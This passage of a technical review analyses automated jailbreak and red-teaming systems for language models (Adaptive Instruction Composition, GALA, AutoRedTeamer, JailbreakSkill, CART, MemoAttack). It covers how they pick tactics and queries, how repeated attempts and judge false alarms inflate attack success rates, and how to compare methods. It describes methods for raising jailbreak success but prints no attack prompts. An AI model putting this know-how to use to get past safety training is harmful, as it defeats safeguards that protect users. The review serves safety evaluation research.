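Zymet and colleagues also noticed the difference, and suggest that the targets' training protects them against particular classes of query but not necessarily of tactic. However, counting distinct tactics is a weak test of whether the learner used some tactics much more than others. A system that never used half of the listed tactics could still reach 86% of the even spread on Llama 3 70B, because thousands of tactics would remain.

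The random runs give better evidence on how much queries and tactics differ, because there the system had no preferences. On Mistral, random choice had 2,521 successes. If all queries were equally easy, about 62 of these would have been repeats of a query that had already succeeded. The actual number was 113, which means that some queries succeed much more often than others. For tactics, equal success rates would give about 224 repeats, and there were 228. Llama 3.3 70B shows the same pattern, with 67 repeated queries where equal difficulty would give 33, and 134 repeated tactics where it would give 120. (The paper lists 876 distinct tactics for the 876 random successes on Llama 3 70B. Random drawing should produce about 28 repeats, so this figure is probably a copying error.)

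The excess of repeated queries also gives a rough estimate of how much success rates differ between queries. On Mistral, it implies a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points around the average of 25%. This would happen if, for example, a fifth of the queries succeeded 70% of the time and the rest 14%. A learner that used only the easy fifth and picked tactics at random would then reach 70%, more than the aggressive setting averaged over its run. The off-topic filter adds some error to the estimate because it rejects some queries more often than others, but the spread is large enough that favoring easy queries could explain the whole gain.

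Other studies also find large differences between queries. Shukla and colleagues found that their complex queries succeeded 11% more often than simple ones even without a tactic. A statistical analysis in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) finds that a prompt one standard deviation easier than average has nearly seven times the odds of success, after accounting for the target, attack strategy and scenario. However, these were finished test prompts, so some of the variation comes from their wording.

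Tactics mattered much less here than in the experiments of Shukla and colleagues, where bandits that ignored the query did well. Their 70 tactics were complete published jailbreaks, some of which worked far better than others on a given model. A WildTeaming tactic is a short description that the attacker model turns into a prompt, and the way the attacker writes prompts may even out much of the difference between good and poor descriptions.

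None of this rules out a benefit from pairing. Comparing the full network with a version without the hidden layer would measure that benefit, and testing versions that receive only the query or only the tactic would show how much each contributes on its own. The ablations Zymet and colleagues report include none of these three versions.

Another test takes less compute because it needs no new training. The tester could take the combinations the system chose late in its run, shuffle the tactics among the queries, and attack the target with both the original and shuffled combinations. If the success rates are the same, the pairing contributed nothing. With 2,000 attempts for each version, the test would probably detect a difference of five percentage points.

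Finding easy queries is useful because a developer needs to know which topics the model's safety training has missed. But a tester who has to cover a fixed list of queries can't favor the easy ones, and can improve the results only by choosing better tactics.

### What the judge rewards

A query can be "easy" because the target answers it or because the judge readily labels the answer unsafe. On Llama 3 70B, about 24% of the subtle setting's successful queries concerned mental health and another 15% concerned medical misinformation. The aggressive setting concentrated even more on medical and health topics.

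The judge's definition of unsafe content may have encouraged this. Llama Guard 2's specialised advice category covers any reply containing specialised medical, financial or legal advice (Meta, 2024). Maple and colleagues left this category out of their jailbreak benchmark, and in the wider safety standard they use, the verdict on such advice depends partly on whether the reply has a disclaimer. In one of Zymet and colleagues' example attacks, the target assures a user that exercise can replace therapy. This bad advice is a much milder failure than help with a weapon, but the learner gets the same reward for both.

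The judge, Llama Guard 2, doesn't cover defamation or elections, because judging them requires up-to-date facts. If the target writes a defamatory article, the judge will probably label it safe, and the learner will shift to other topics. A lack of successes on defamation is therefore not evidence that the target refuses such requests.

On Meta's test set, Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged 4% of safe texts. At that rate, about 380 of the 876 successes from random pairing on Llama 3 70B would be false alarms. The same rate can't explain the aggressive setting's 4,500 successes, unless the learner found combinations that Llama Guard 2 wrongly flags much more often.

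Some evidence suggests this can happen. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human ratings of 6,642 replies that five attack methods had drawn from four open-weight models. Four automated judges, including a later version of Llama Guard, did little better than chance at telling harmful replies from harmless ones, and their accuracy varied with the topic. Human readers didn't find the replies more harmful as the attacks were optimised. But the readers saw only replies that another automated judge had flagged, so easy refusals were missing and the judges' accuracy looks worse than it would on ordinary output.

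The judge's errors also complicate the transfer results. Llama Guard 2 judged both targets, so a learner fitted to what the judge tends to flag on one target would keep that advantage on the other. To check for this, human readers could rate a few hundred successes from the random and aggressive runs without knowing which system produced them. If they reject a larger share of the aggressive successes, part of the gain comes from the judge's errors.

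### The baseline, the runs and the targets

The random system was slightly weaker than the published version of WildTeaming because Zymet and colleagues left the filter for overly mild prompts out of both systems. WildTeaming's developers had trained that filter's classifier in-house. In the Vicuna trial in *WildTeaming at Scale*, adding this filter to the off-topic one cut the average number of attempts per success from 2.95 to 2.46, which means about a fifth more successes per attempt.

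A similar improvement would raise random choice on Llama 3.3 70B from 18.3% to about 22%, close to the subtle setting's 24.7%. The filter would presumably help the learning system too, but perhaps less, since that system can learn that mild prompts fail. The aggressive setting's lead is too large for the filter to explain.

Each combination of setting and target has one reported result, without error bars or repeated runs. This matters little for random choice, whose 10,000 attempts are independent, but a learner's later attempts depend on its earlier ones. A few lucky early successes could steer it towards one group of topics, and a second run might settle on another. The aggressive setting beat random choice by at least 31 points on every target, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The subtle setting's 6-point lead on Llama 3.3 70B and the exact counts of distinct queries are less certain.

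Zymet and colleagues also chose the aggressive λ for Mistral after seeing how different values performed on Mistral, so that result may be slightly better than it would be on a new target.

The experiments covered only three open-weight models, a limit the paper attributes to internal constraints, and none is a current frontier model. Among these three, learning helped most where random choice did worst. The aggressive setting multiplied the success rate by 2.3 on Mistral, 3.0 on Llama 3.3 70B and 5.1 on Llama 3 70B. The multiple may not keep growing on stronger targets, because the learner needs successes to learn from. Random choice finds about 88 successes in the first 1,000 attempts on Llama 3 70B. If it found only about one on a stronger model, the learner would choose almost at random for most of those attempts.

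## Systems that keep a memory of what worked

The network in Adaptive Instruction Composition stores what it has learned in 2,201 weights, which people can't interpret. Other systems record results as counts, written notes or logs of past attempts, and consult them before each new test. An early example is AutoDAN-Turbo, which keeps a library of strategies and their score gains.

Two of the four systems in this section have a language model read the record and plan the next attempt. *Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one, called GALA, and *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the other. The remaining two apply a bandit rule to the record. *JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of UCB, and *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses Thompson sampling.

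| System | What it stores | What picks the next test | Does the tactic depend on the kind of query? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GALA | Tactics and a written guide to which ones suit which goals | A language model | Yes, through the guide |
| AutoRedTeamer | Success rate, cost and use of each attack, results of combinations, and past cases | A language model | Yes, through similar past cases |
| JailbreakSkill | Average score of each tactic in each risk category | A UCB rule | Yes, through the risk category |
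| CART | Number of tests and failures in each risk category, and a log of every test | Thompson sampling for the category, mostly chance for the tactic | Hardly |

### GALA: a written guide from goals to tactics

GALA talks to the target for up to five turns. Its attacker model starts with six broad tactics and examples of each. After a conversation it considers successful, it writes down any new tactic it used and updates a guide to which tactics suit which types of goal, such as writing code or violating someone's privacy. Before each turn, it reads the guide and its notes on the conversation so far, then picks a known tactic or tries something new.

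When a conversation fails, GALA's attacker model identifies the phrases that probably caused the refusal. It uses this advice about wording only if it tries the same query again, because Chen and colleagues suspected that the advice would mislead the system on other queries.

The researchers tested GALA on the 100 queries in JailbreakBench, a public list, against GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each query got a second conversation if the attacker model classified the first as a failure. The strongest baseline was GOAT, an earlier conversational attacker with a fixed set of tactics. The researchers gave it the same six tactics as GALA. GALA succeeded on 87% to 92% of the queries, depending on the target, and GOAT on 80% to 86%.

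On the smaller Llama, GALA reached 80% with no learning, 83% with only the guide, 83% with only the advice about wording, and 87% with both. Without learning it did no better than GOAT, so learning may account for its whole lead over GOAT on that target. But the guide alone added three queries out of 100, and a second run could easily differ by that much.

The choice of attacker model mattered far more. When Chen and colleagues replaced the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GALA's success rate on the same target fell from 87% to 51%. The weaker model wrote blunter prompts and sometimes misclassified partial compliance as refusal. The attacker model also determines which conversations count as successes for the guide, so such mistakes can end up in the memory.

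### AutoRedTeamer: success rates and similar cases

AutoRedTeamer tracks each attack's success rate, the number of model calls it takes and how often the system has used it. It also records how well combinations of attacks have worked and which attacks it chose for past queries. For a new query, it looks up past queries with similar embeddings. A language model reads all this, picks an attack and justifies the choice. Its instructions are to balance proven combinations against rarely used attacks.

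A second component extends the library by searching for recent research papers and turning promising methods into code. It tries each new attack on a few HarmBench queries and revises any that succeed less than 30% of the time. In the main experiment, the library started with four attacks, and this component added eight.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 240 HarmBench queries. It used 9 to 16 model calls per query on average, depending on the target, plus 82 calls to build the library. The targets date from 2024 or earlier. The table gives success rates in percent.

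| Target | AutoRedTeamer | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82 | 60 | 60 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 53 | 66 | 76 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96 | 81 | 88 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Zhou and colleagues write that AutoRedTeamer had the higher success rate on every target, but in their figures AutoDAN-Turbo is ahead on GPT-4o and level on Mixtral. AutoRedTeamer's lead on Claude is smaller than it looks, because a single human-written jailbreak from the starting library had a 14% success rate there.

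In an ablation on GPT-4o, the full system succeeded on 69% of the queries, compared with 43% without its memory of past results and 12% when it picked attacks at random. Both baselines are weak, however, because PAIR, one of the attacks in the library, scored 53% by itself.

Another result suggests that the memory's main benefit was finding one good combination. Zhou and colleagues took the ten best combinations from the memory after the run on Llama 3.1 70B and tested each one separately on HarmBench. The best scored 83%, while the full system, which chose a combination for each query, had scored 82%. Selecting the best of ten after testing slightly inflates its score, but matching attacks to queries can't have added much on this target. A simple bandit algorithm that treated each combination as an option could probably have found the same one.

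### JailbreakSkill: a score for each tactic and risk category

JailbreakSkill starts with 16 tactics, which it calls "skills", and stores each one in a file of instructions. For each skill in each risk category, it records the number of attempts and the judge's average score. It ranks the skills for a new query by the UCB formula, with c set to 0.45, counting only attempts in that query's category. The formula uses the judge's average score instead of the success rate, so a near miss also raises a skill's rank. Skills not yet tried in the category go first. The system tries the skills in ranked order, updates the ranking after every attempt, and stops at the first success or after ten attempts. It never uses the same skill twice on one query.

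The tests covered 520 queries from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, with eight targets, most of them from 2026. Every method could call the target at most ten times per query. JailbreakSkill succeeded on average on 72.0% of AdvBench queries and 68.1% of those from HarmBench. TAP, the best of four older methods, reached 70.9% and 54.6%. On AdvBench, JailbreakSkill trailed TAP on three of the newer commercial models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

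To measure what the record contributes, Wen and colleagues calculated how the same skills would do in random order. The average success rates fell to 63.9% on AdvBench and 60.7% on HarmBench, so the ranking added about eight and seven points respectively. Pooled over both lists and all targets, trying all 16 skills succeeds on 72.6% of the queries. With only ten attempts, random order succeeds on about 62.5% and the UCB ranking on about 70.3%, so the ranking recovers roughly three-quarters of the successes that random order loses by stopping at ten.

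The ranking improved on random order by only one point on Llama 3.3 70B, where random order already succeeded on 98% of AdvBench queries, but by 24 points on MAGIC-14B. Since the test compares the ranking only with random order, it doesn't show whether keeping separate records for each risk category helps. One ranking per target might work as well, as it did in Shukla and colleagues' experiments.

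After JailbreakSkill has gone through all the queries, a language model looks for patterns in the failed attempts in each category, then revises a skill, merges several or writes a new one. The system keeps the resulting skill if it succeeds on at least one query for which every earlier attempt had failed. With up to 20 further attempts per query, the average success rate across five of the targets rose by 17.5 points on AdvBench, to 74.2%, and by 13.4 points on HarmBench, to 67.9%.

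Some of this increase comes from the extra attempts. On GPT-5.4, PAIR gained 16 points on AdvBench when its limit rose from 10 to 30 attempts. But JailbreakSkill gained 49 points there, so the new skills must account for much of its gain.

Keeping a skill after one success could also fill the library with skills that worked by luck. Wen and colleagues checked this by testing seven of the most productive new skills on queries that weren't used to write them. With one attempt per query, their average success rate was 36% on the targets they came from, 41% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 26% on GLM 5.2. These seven skills clearly generalize, though the rest of the library may not.

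### CART: learning the topic and drawing the tactic

CART, from Microsoft, uses its memory mainly to decide what to test. It covers 12 risk categories, which include hallucination and excessive refusal as well as jailbreaks, so many of the failures it finds are not harmful answers. After testing each category once, it chooses among them by Thompson sampling, based on how many tests in each category have found a failure.

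The system then picks one of its 12 strategies mostly at random, whatever the category. On a fixed schedule, about every fourth test starts from a stored benchmark case instead. The record still affects the wording, because the attacker model reads excerpts from recent tests in the category and has to write something different from them.

The main experiment covered seven models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each run had 1,000 rounds on two collections of text cases, or 3,200 rounds on cases for agents that use tools. The baseline sent the stored test prompts to the target unchanged. CART found a higher failure rate than the baseline on every target that had one.

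The comparison with the baseline doesn't show that the memory helped, because the baseline also lacked the strategies and the attacker model that rewrites prompts. A fairer control would keep the strategies and the attacker model but pick categories at random.

A further experiment suggests the attacker model mattered most. Zhang and colleagues ran CART against one target, Kimi K2.6, using seven models as both attackers and judges in every possible pairing. All 49 runs used the same selection method. With GPT-5.5 as attacker, CART averaged a failure rate of 58%, while no other attacker averaged more than 26%. Differences between attackers accounted for 74% of the variation in the results, and differences between judges for 6%. The remaining 20% came from the particular pairing or from chance, which can't be separated because each pairing ran only once.

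### Having a memory and choosing from it

A memory can help by supplying tactics that worked before or by showing which to try next. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested these two uses separately. Its system, MemoAttack, stores each tactic with a template, examples and a record of results. It ranks the tactics by Thompson sampling, with one probability distribution for partial progress and another for full success, and adjusts the ranking to the current state of the attack. A language model then writes the prompt.

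The comparison of the versions used 150 AdvBench queries against Qwen3.5, a 2026 model. An attempt is one step of the search, and a failed query counts as 80 attempts, the maximum.

| Version | Success rate (%) | Average attempts per query |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93.3 | 16.6 |
| Memory, but random choice from it | 78.7 | 37.5 |
| No memory | 72.0 | 40.7 |

Adding a memory and choosing from it at random gained less than 7 points, or 10 queries, which could be due to chance. Adding the selection rule gained almost 15 more points and cut the number of attempts by more than half. In a longer run of 400 shuffled queries, the average number of attempts fell from 19.7 over the first 50 queries to 10.9 over the last 50.

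*Agent Against Agent* (2026), which concerns prompt injection, also finds that memory helps. Its attacker keeps both a library of strategies and a record of lessons from the current set of tests, and removing either one lowered the success rate with both attacker models. A filter that showed the attacker only the relevant strategies made its input much shorter without reducing success.

### How much data each approach needs

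These systems can only be compared indirectly with a contextual bandit, because they used different tactics, targets and judges. A language model has an advantage at the start because its training has already given it some information about tactics, while the network of Zymet and colleagues starts with none.

Planning can work without any record of past queries. *MAD-MAX* (Schoepf, Hameed and colleagues, 2025) gave a language model 129 known tactics, sorted into 11 groups, and had it pick the groups and pairs of tactics that seemed most promising for each query. The system succeeded on 48 of 50 queries against GPT-4o, compared with 22 for TAP. It also merged its most promising prompts after each round, so the result can't be attributed to planning alone.

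A table of results like JailbreakSkill's needs little data if the library is small. HarmBench has seven risk categories, so 112 attempts are enough to try each of 16 skills once in every category. But with the 13,311 WildTeaming tactics, the table would have about 93,000 cells, nine times the 10,000 attempts in a run at Capital One. A contextual bandit can handle a list of this size because it generalises between similar tactics.

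Long lists are a problem for language models too. According to Schoepf and colleagues, an earlier system, RedAgent, did worse once its memory held more than 25 examples. MAD-MAX therefore has its planner choose groups of tactics before individual ones. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) warns that exploration by language alone can become unstable with many options or noisy rewards. Rewards in red teaming are always somewhat noisy because judges make mistakes.

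### Reading the record and adding to it

A safety team can read GALA's guide or JailbreakSkill's table to see which tactics seem to work on which topics. To get the same information from a neural network, the team would have to collect its predictions for many combinations and summarise them. CART keeps the most evidence, storing every prompt, reply and verdict along with the benchmark case each test came from.

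Text is easier to read than numbers, but it can be harder to tell from text how strong the evidence is. If a guide recommends a tactic for privacy queries, the reader can't tell whether the advice is based on two successes or fifty unless the guide also gives the counts. The written justifications in AutoRedTeamer are useful for review, but a language model's explanation of a choice isn't always the real reason for it. If a statistical rule makes the choice, a reviewer can check it by recalculating the scores.

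Systems with a language model can also write new tactics, as GALA, AutoRedTeamer and JailbreakSkill all do. The gain in AutoRedTeamer was moderate, with the success rate on Llama 3.1 70B rising from 75% with only the human-written attacks to 82% with the full library. A contextual bandit can't write tactics, but if someone adds one to its list, it can predict the new tactic's success from the embedding before trying it.

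New tactics also need to be tested, and JailbreakSkill ensures this by ranking untried skills first. When a language model chooses the tactics instead, it can keep picking old ones and leave new ones untested.

### Locking on to early successes

Language models tend to explore too little. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that they often settle on the best option so far in simple bandit problems, although further training brings them close to UCB and Thompson sampling. In the earlier example, Thompson sampling still chose a tactic a third of the time after both of its attempts had failed. A language model that reads "0 successes in 2 attempts" may well never try the tactic again.

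*RedEvoAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a memory of what worked can reinforce a planner's existing habits. Suppose an attacker model always tries tactic A first and then switches to tactic B. If A never works and B works in 30 of 100 runs, A still appears in all 30 successful runs. A summary of those runs may include A as a recommended tactic, which leads the attacker to use it even more.

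RedEvoAgent avoids this by crediting only the tactic that came directly before the success, so an earlier tactic gets no credit even if it helped shape the final prompt. The system also tests each new version of its guide on a separate set of queries and keeps the new version only if it does better than the old one.

Another remedy is to record when a lesson applies. *ASPIRE* (2026) stores each lesson with its context, including the conditions under which a strategy may stop working. The attacker uses the lesson as a starting assumption and can override it.

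Statistical rules can also concentrate tests on a few categories, though more gradually. In one 99-round run, CART found no failures in its first 12 tests, one per category, and then found one in round 13. After that failure, Thompson sampling would pick the same category about 19% of the time and each of the others about 7%. But by the end of the run, two categories had received 58 of the 87 tests that followed the first 12, compared with about 15 if the tests had been spread evenly.

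A tester can limit this by changing one number in the formula, such as the 0.45 in JailbreakSkill's ranking or λ in the system of Zymet and colleagues. With a language model, the tester has to reword the instructions and test the result. MemoAttack also retires tactics whose results get worse, but occasionally tries them again in case they have become useful. Without trial periods and retirement, its success rate on Qwen3.5 fell from 93% to 82%.

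## Comparing the efficiency of red-teaming methods

JailbreakSkill succeeded on 72% of AdvBench queries and MemoAttack on 93%, but these attack success rates are not directly comparable. JailbreakSkill had at most ten attempts per query, while MemoAttack had up to 80, and they attacked different targets. Extra attempts raise the share of queries on which at least one attack succeeds, even if the attacks themselves are no better.

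### Three ways to measure efficiency

Success per attempt is the share of all test prompts that succeed. It matters most to a tester who has a fixed number of attempts and wants many successful prompts, for instance as training data.

Success per query within k attempts, often written ASR@k, is the share of queries on which at least one of up to k attempts succeeds. It is a suitable measure when an attacker wants one particular answer and can keep trying.

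Testers can compare the efficiency of red-teaming methods by dividing the attempts, processor time or money a run uses by the number of distinct failures it finds. They have to decide what counts as distinct.

These measures can rank the same systems differently. Each run by Zymet and colleagues took 10 to 12 hours. With Llama 3 70B as the target, a run used ten graphics processors: four for the attacker, four for the target, one for the judge and one for the learning network. This amounts to 100 to 120 processor-hours, compared with 70 to 84 for the smaller Mistral 7B. Random combination took about as long but has no network to train, so it should need one fewer processor.

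At ten hours per run, each success on Llama 3 70B took about 6.2 processor-minutes with random combination and 1.3 with the aggressive setting. The aggressive setting's advantage almost disappeared per distinct query, at 5.7 processor-minutes compared with 6.3 for random combination. The subtle setting took the least time by this measure, at 4.5 processor-minutes.

### How repeated attempts raise the success rate

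Suppose every attempt on a query succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 3% and k is 150, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.97¹⁵⁰, or about 1%, so a method that fails on 97% of its attempts still scores about 99%.

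The formula applies to a single query. It can mislead if a tester enters the average success rate per attempt across many queries, as these three cases with the same average show.

| Chance of success per attempt | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% on every query | 3% | 26% | 99% |
| 6% on half of the queries, 0% on the rest | 3% | 23% | 50% |
| 30% on a tenth of the queries, 0% on the rest | 3% | 10% | 10% |

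For a given average, the result is highest when all queries are equally easy. Attempts also have to be independent, which they aren't in a system like PAIR, where each prompt revises an earlier one. If the underlying idea doesn't work, the next version will probably fail too.

The method that works better with one attempt can be the worse one with 15, because methods' success rates grow at different speeds as attempts are added. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found such a reversal in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, using 159 HarmBench queries against GPT-4.1 mini. A method that randomly changes letters and capitals had a lower success rate at first than a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, but a higher one by the fifteenth attempt.

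Feng and colleagues describe the spread of success rates across queries with a Beta distribution, the same family of curves that Thompson sampling uses. For large k this gives:

ASR@k ≈ 1 − C / kᵇ

C and b are estimated from a smaller test. If b is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves the share of queries on which nothing has worked. From 100 attempts per query, this method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points.

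Putting each query's measured success rate into the simple formula gave an average error of 12 points. A query with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of failing in all of its first 100 attempts. The formula then predicts that the query will never succeed, although it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

To measure how reliable an attack is, *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a query as broken only if all k attempts succeed, whereas the usual rule requires only one success. Its success rate therefore falls as k grows. With five attempts, an attack that works 90% of the time would score 59% under this rule and over 99.9% under the usual one.

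The names for these rules are also inconsistent. "Top-1" sometimes means the share of queries on which at least one of several prompts worked, and sometimes the success rate of the single best prompt over all queries. If ten prompts each work on a different tenth of the queries, the score is 100% by the first definition and 10% by the second.

### When two success rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue that red-teaming papers often compare attack success rates (ASRs) that aren't comparable. This is like calling a new treatment better because more of its patients survived for two years than survived for three years on the old one. They treat a measured ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as a success, which requests an attacker might make, and the conditions of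 the attack, including the number of attempts.

They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The underlying probabilities must be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and the measured rates must accurately estimate those probabilities, which they call measurement validity. If either condition fails, more data or narrower error bars can't fix the comparison.

Their main example of incoherence is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported that a method called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests against Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation sampled eight replies under each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words, or 392 replies per request, and a scoring model chose the most promising one for the judge. GCG optimised its suffix for 500 steps, but the target then gave only one reply per request.

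Even a method with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest also testing 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG produced during its run.

They then reran the experiment with 49 replies under every setting. A single reply succeeded around 20% of the time except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words), but the chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but they gave a small chance of success to others that had almost none, and that small chance becomes large over 49 tries.

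Repeating a plain request can work about as well as an elaborate jailbreak. The JailbreakRadar study gave 17 attack methods about 50 tries per request but tried each plain request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each to Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, at a high temperature. They got at least one reply judged harmful for 83% of the requests. The best attack in the original study had reached 88% on this model, and most others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but a new attack method's success rate is impressive only if it beats repetition.

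Many of those 160 requests were also fairly innocent. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten about political activities and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven, and would not break it in two. Several asked only whether the model *could* help with a campaign. This failure of measurement validity casts doubt on JailbreakRadar's finding that models were especially weak on politics.

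### Errors by the judge

Even with the right requests and equal numbers of attempts, the judge can distort a comparison. Let α be the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. For single attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as:

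expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. Yet one system scores 60% and the other 46%. This happens, for instance, if the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on one system, and 76% and 16% on the other:

0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

Equal accuracy on both systems doesn't make the comparison fair, because the judge wrongly flags more harmless replies on one and misses more harmful replies on the other. The same can happen between two attack methods if one produces stranger replies than the other.

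Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two models. With fixed rules as the judge, an attack succeeded on 24% of requests against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%. They also suspect that the judge is responsible for HarmBench's finding that success rates depend on the length of the reply, since adding text to the end of a harmful reply rarely makes it harmless.

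The errors of HarmBench's own judge are fairly well known. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared it with the majority vote of three human annotators on 596 replies. The judge caught 97.4% of the harmful replies (its recall), but only 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful (its precision). These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 52 of 326 harmless replies, or 16%. Gao recommends that every paper reporting an ASR also report its judge's recall and precision.

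False alarms do more damage when a method can keep trying until the judge flags something. Suppose a target never gives a harmful answer and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies. Within 150 attempts, the measured success rate would be:

1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

If the target does give harmful answers with probability p, the chance that the first flagged reply is really harmful is:

TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

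With a true positive rate of 97.4% and a false positive rate of 1%, about two-thirds of first flags are correct when p is 2%, but only one in six is correct when p is 0.2%. First flags are therefore wrong most often on the queries that the target handles best.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports this effect for Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts per query and benefits more than most attacks from false alarms. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies per query instead of stopping at one.

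### Adaptive Instruction Composition on HarmBench

Zymet and colleagues tested their system on 400 HarmBench behaviours, where it chose only the tactic and had up to 150 attempts at each behaviour. It had already learned from 10,000 attempts on each target and did not learn further during the test. Both targets are now out of date. These are some of the reported success rates, in percent.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
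|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Instruction Composition | 100.0 | 93.4 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 97.6 | 67.2 |
| TAP | 62.5 | 24.4 |
| PAIR | 52.5 | 21.5 |

The choice of the 400 behaviours adds only two to five points of uncertainty to the Llama figures, so chance doesn't explain the 26-point lead over AutoDAN-Turbo. On Mistral, the lead is about ten behaviours.

Zymet and colleagues measured only the top row. They took the other rows from the AutoDAN-Turbo paper by Liu and colleagues, whose experiment differed in several ways.

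| | Adaptive Instruction Composition | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per behaviour in the test | Up to 150 | Up to 150 |
| Earlier learning | 10,000 attempts on other queries | Up to 7,500 attempts on 50 other requests, then up to 300,000 on the HarmBench behaviours |
| Tactics supplied at the start | 13,311 | None |
| Attacker model | Mixtral | Gemma 7B for the 97.6%, Llama 3 70B for the 67.2% |
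| What ends the attempts early | A success according to the HarmBench judge | A high score from a separate model |

Counting the earlier learning makes the result of Zymet and colleagues more impressive. Their 10,000 learning attempts add 25 per behaviour when spread over 400 behaviours, while AutoDAN-Turbo could use up to 750 per behaviour in its five learning rounds on HarmBench. AutoDAN-Turbo had also practised on the same behaviours that were in the test.

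However, Adaptive Instruction Composition started with a large library of known tactics, so its higher score may be due more to a better library than to a better way of choosing from it.

The stopping rule also favours Adaptive Instruction Composition, which keeps trying, up to 150 times, until the HarmBench judge scores a reply as a success. AutoDAN-Turbo stops when its own scoring model reports a success, and if that model is wrong, the HarmBench judge counts the behaviour as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues found that using a separate scorer lowered success only modestly in their experiment, but that scorer had the same kind of training as the judge. AutoDAN-Turbo's scorer was a general-purpose model, Gemma 7B, whose scores may have matched the HarmBench judge's less often.

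The test had no random-tactic baseline, so we can only estimate how much learning contributed. On Mistral, it probably contributed very little. Jiang and colleagues had already reached a 95% success rate on 159 HarmBench queries against a Mistral 7B model by combining tactics almost entirely at random. Liu and colleagues found that requests with no jailbreak succeeded on 46% of the behaviours against "Mistral Tiny", presumably the same model that Zymet and colleagues tested.

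On Llama 3 70B, random combination succeeded in 8.8% of attempts in the main experiment, though with different queries and a different judge. If random tactics did ten times worse on HarmBench, succeeding in 0.88% of attempts on every behaviour, they would still reach a 73% success rate within 150 attempts, compared with AutoDAN-Turbo's 67.2%. The real figure would be lower if some behaviours were much harder than others. Still, random choice might well have beaten AutoDAN-Turbo, and the learning might account for only a modest part of the 93.4%.

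False alarms could also have contributed. If the HarmBench judge wrongly flagged 1.8% of replies, that alone would produce a score of 93.4% within 150 attempts. Its actual error rate in this test is unknown. The 16% in Gao's comparison was measured on replies meant for testing the judge, and plain refusals are probably much easier to classify. Attempts on each behaviour stopped at the first flagged reply, so human readers could check every success on Llama 3 70B by reading fewer than 400 replies.

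### Attempts per success

A score within 150 attempts doesn't show how quickly a method succeeds. Liu and colleagues found that, on Llama 3 70B, AutoDAN-Turbo with its finished library needed an average of 3.9 attempts per success, compared with 49.8 for PAIR and 47.6 for TAP. These averages exclude behaviours on which a method never succeeded, so a method that succeeded only on the easiest behaviours could look very efficient.

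Zymet and colleagues don't report the average number of attempts per success, but we can estimate it roughly from their running time. The HarmBench test took about ten hours, which would allow 8,300 to 10,000 attempts at the speed of their other runs. Adaptive Instruction Composition failed on about 26 behaviours on Llama 3 70B, using 150 attempts on each. The remaining attempts average roughly 12 to 16 per success. AutoDAN-Turbo may therefore have needed fewer attempts on the behaviours it could solve, but Adaptive Instruction Composition solved more behaviours.

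AutoDAN-Turbo's low average also excludes the queries used to build the library. When Liu and colleagues limited it to 4,000 queries in total, or ten per behaviour, its success rates ranged from 6% to 20% across six targets. It still beat the older methods on five of the six, but by much less than after full training.

### The case for paying to learn

The main argument for a learning phase that uses many attempts is that the tester can reuse the result. The 10,000 attempts average 25 per behaviour if the system tests 400 behaviours, but only 2.5 if it tests 4,000. If random tactics need 20 attempts per success and learned ones need 10, the savings equal the attempts spent on learning after 1,000 successes.

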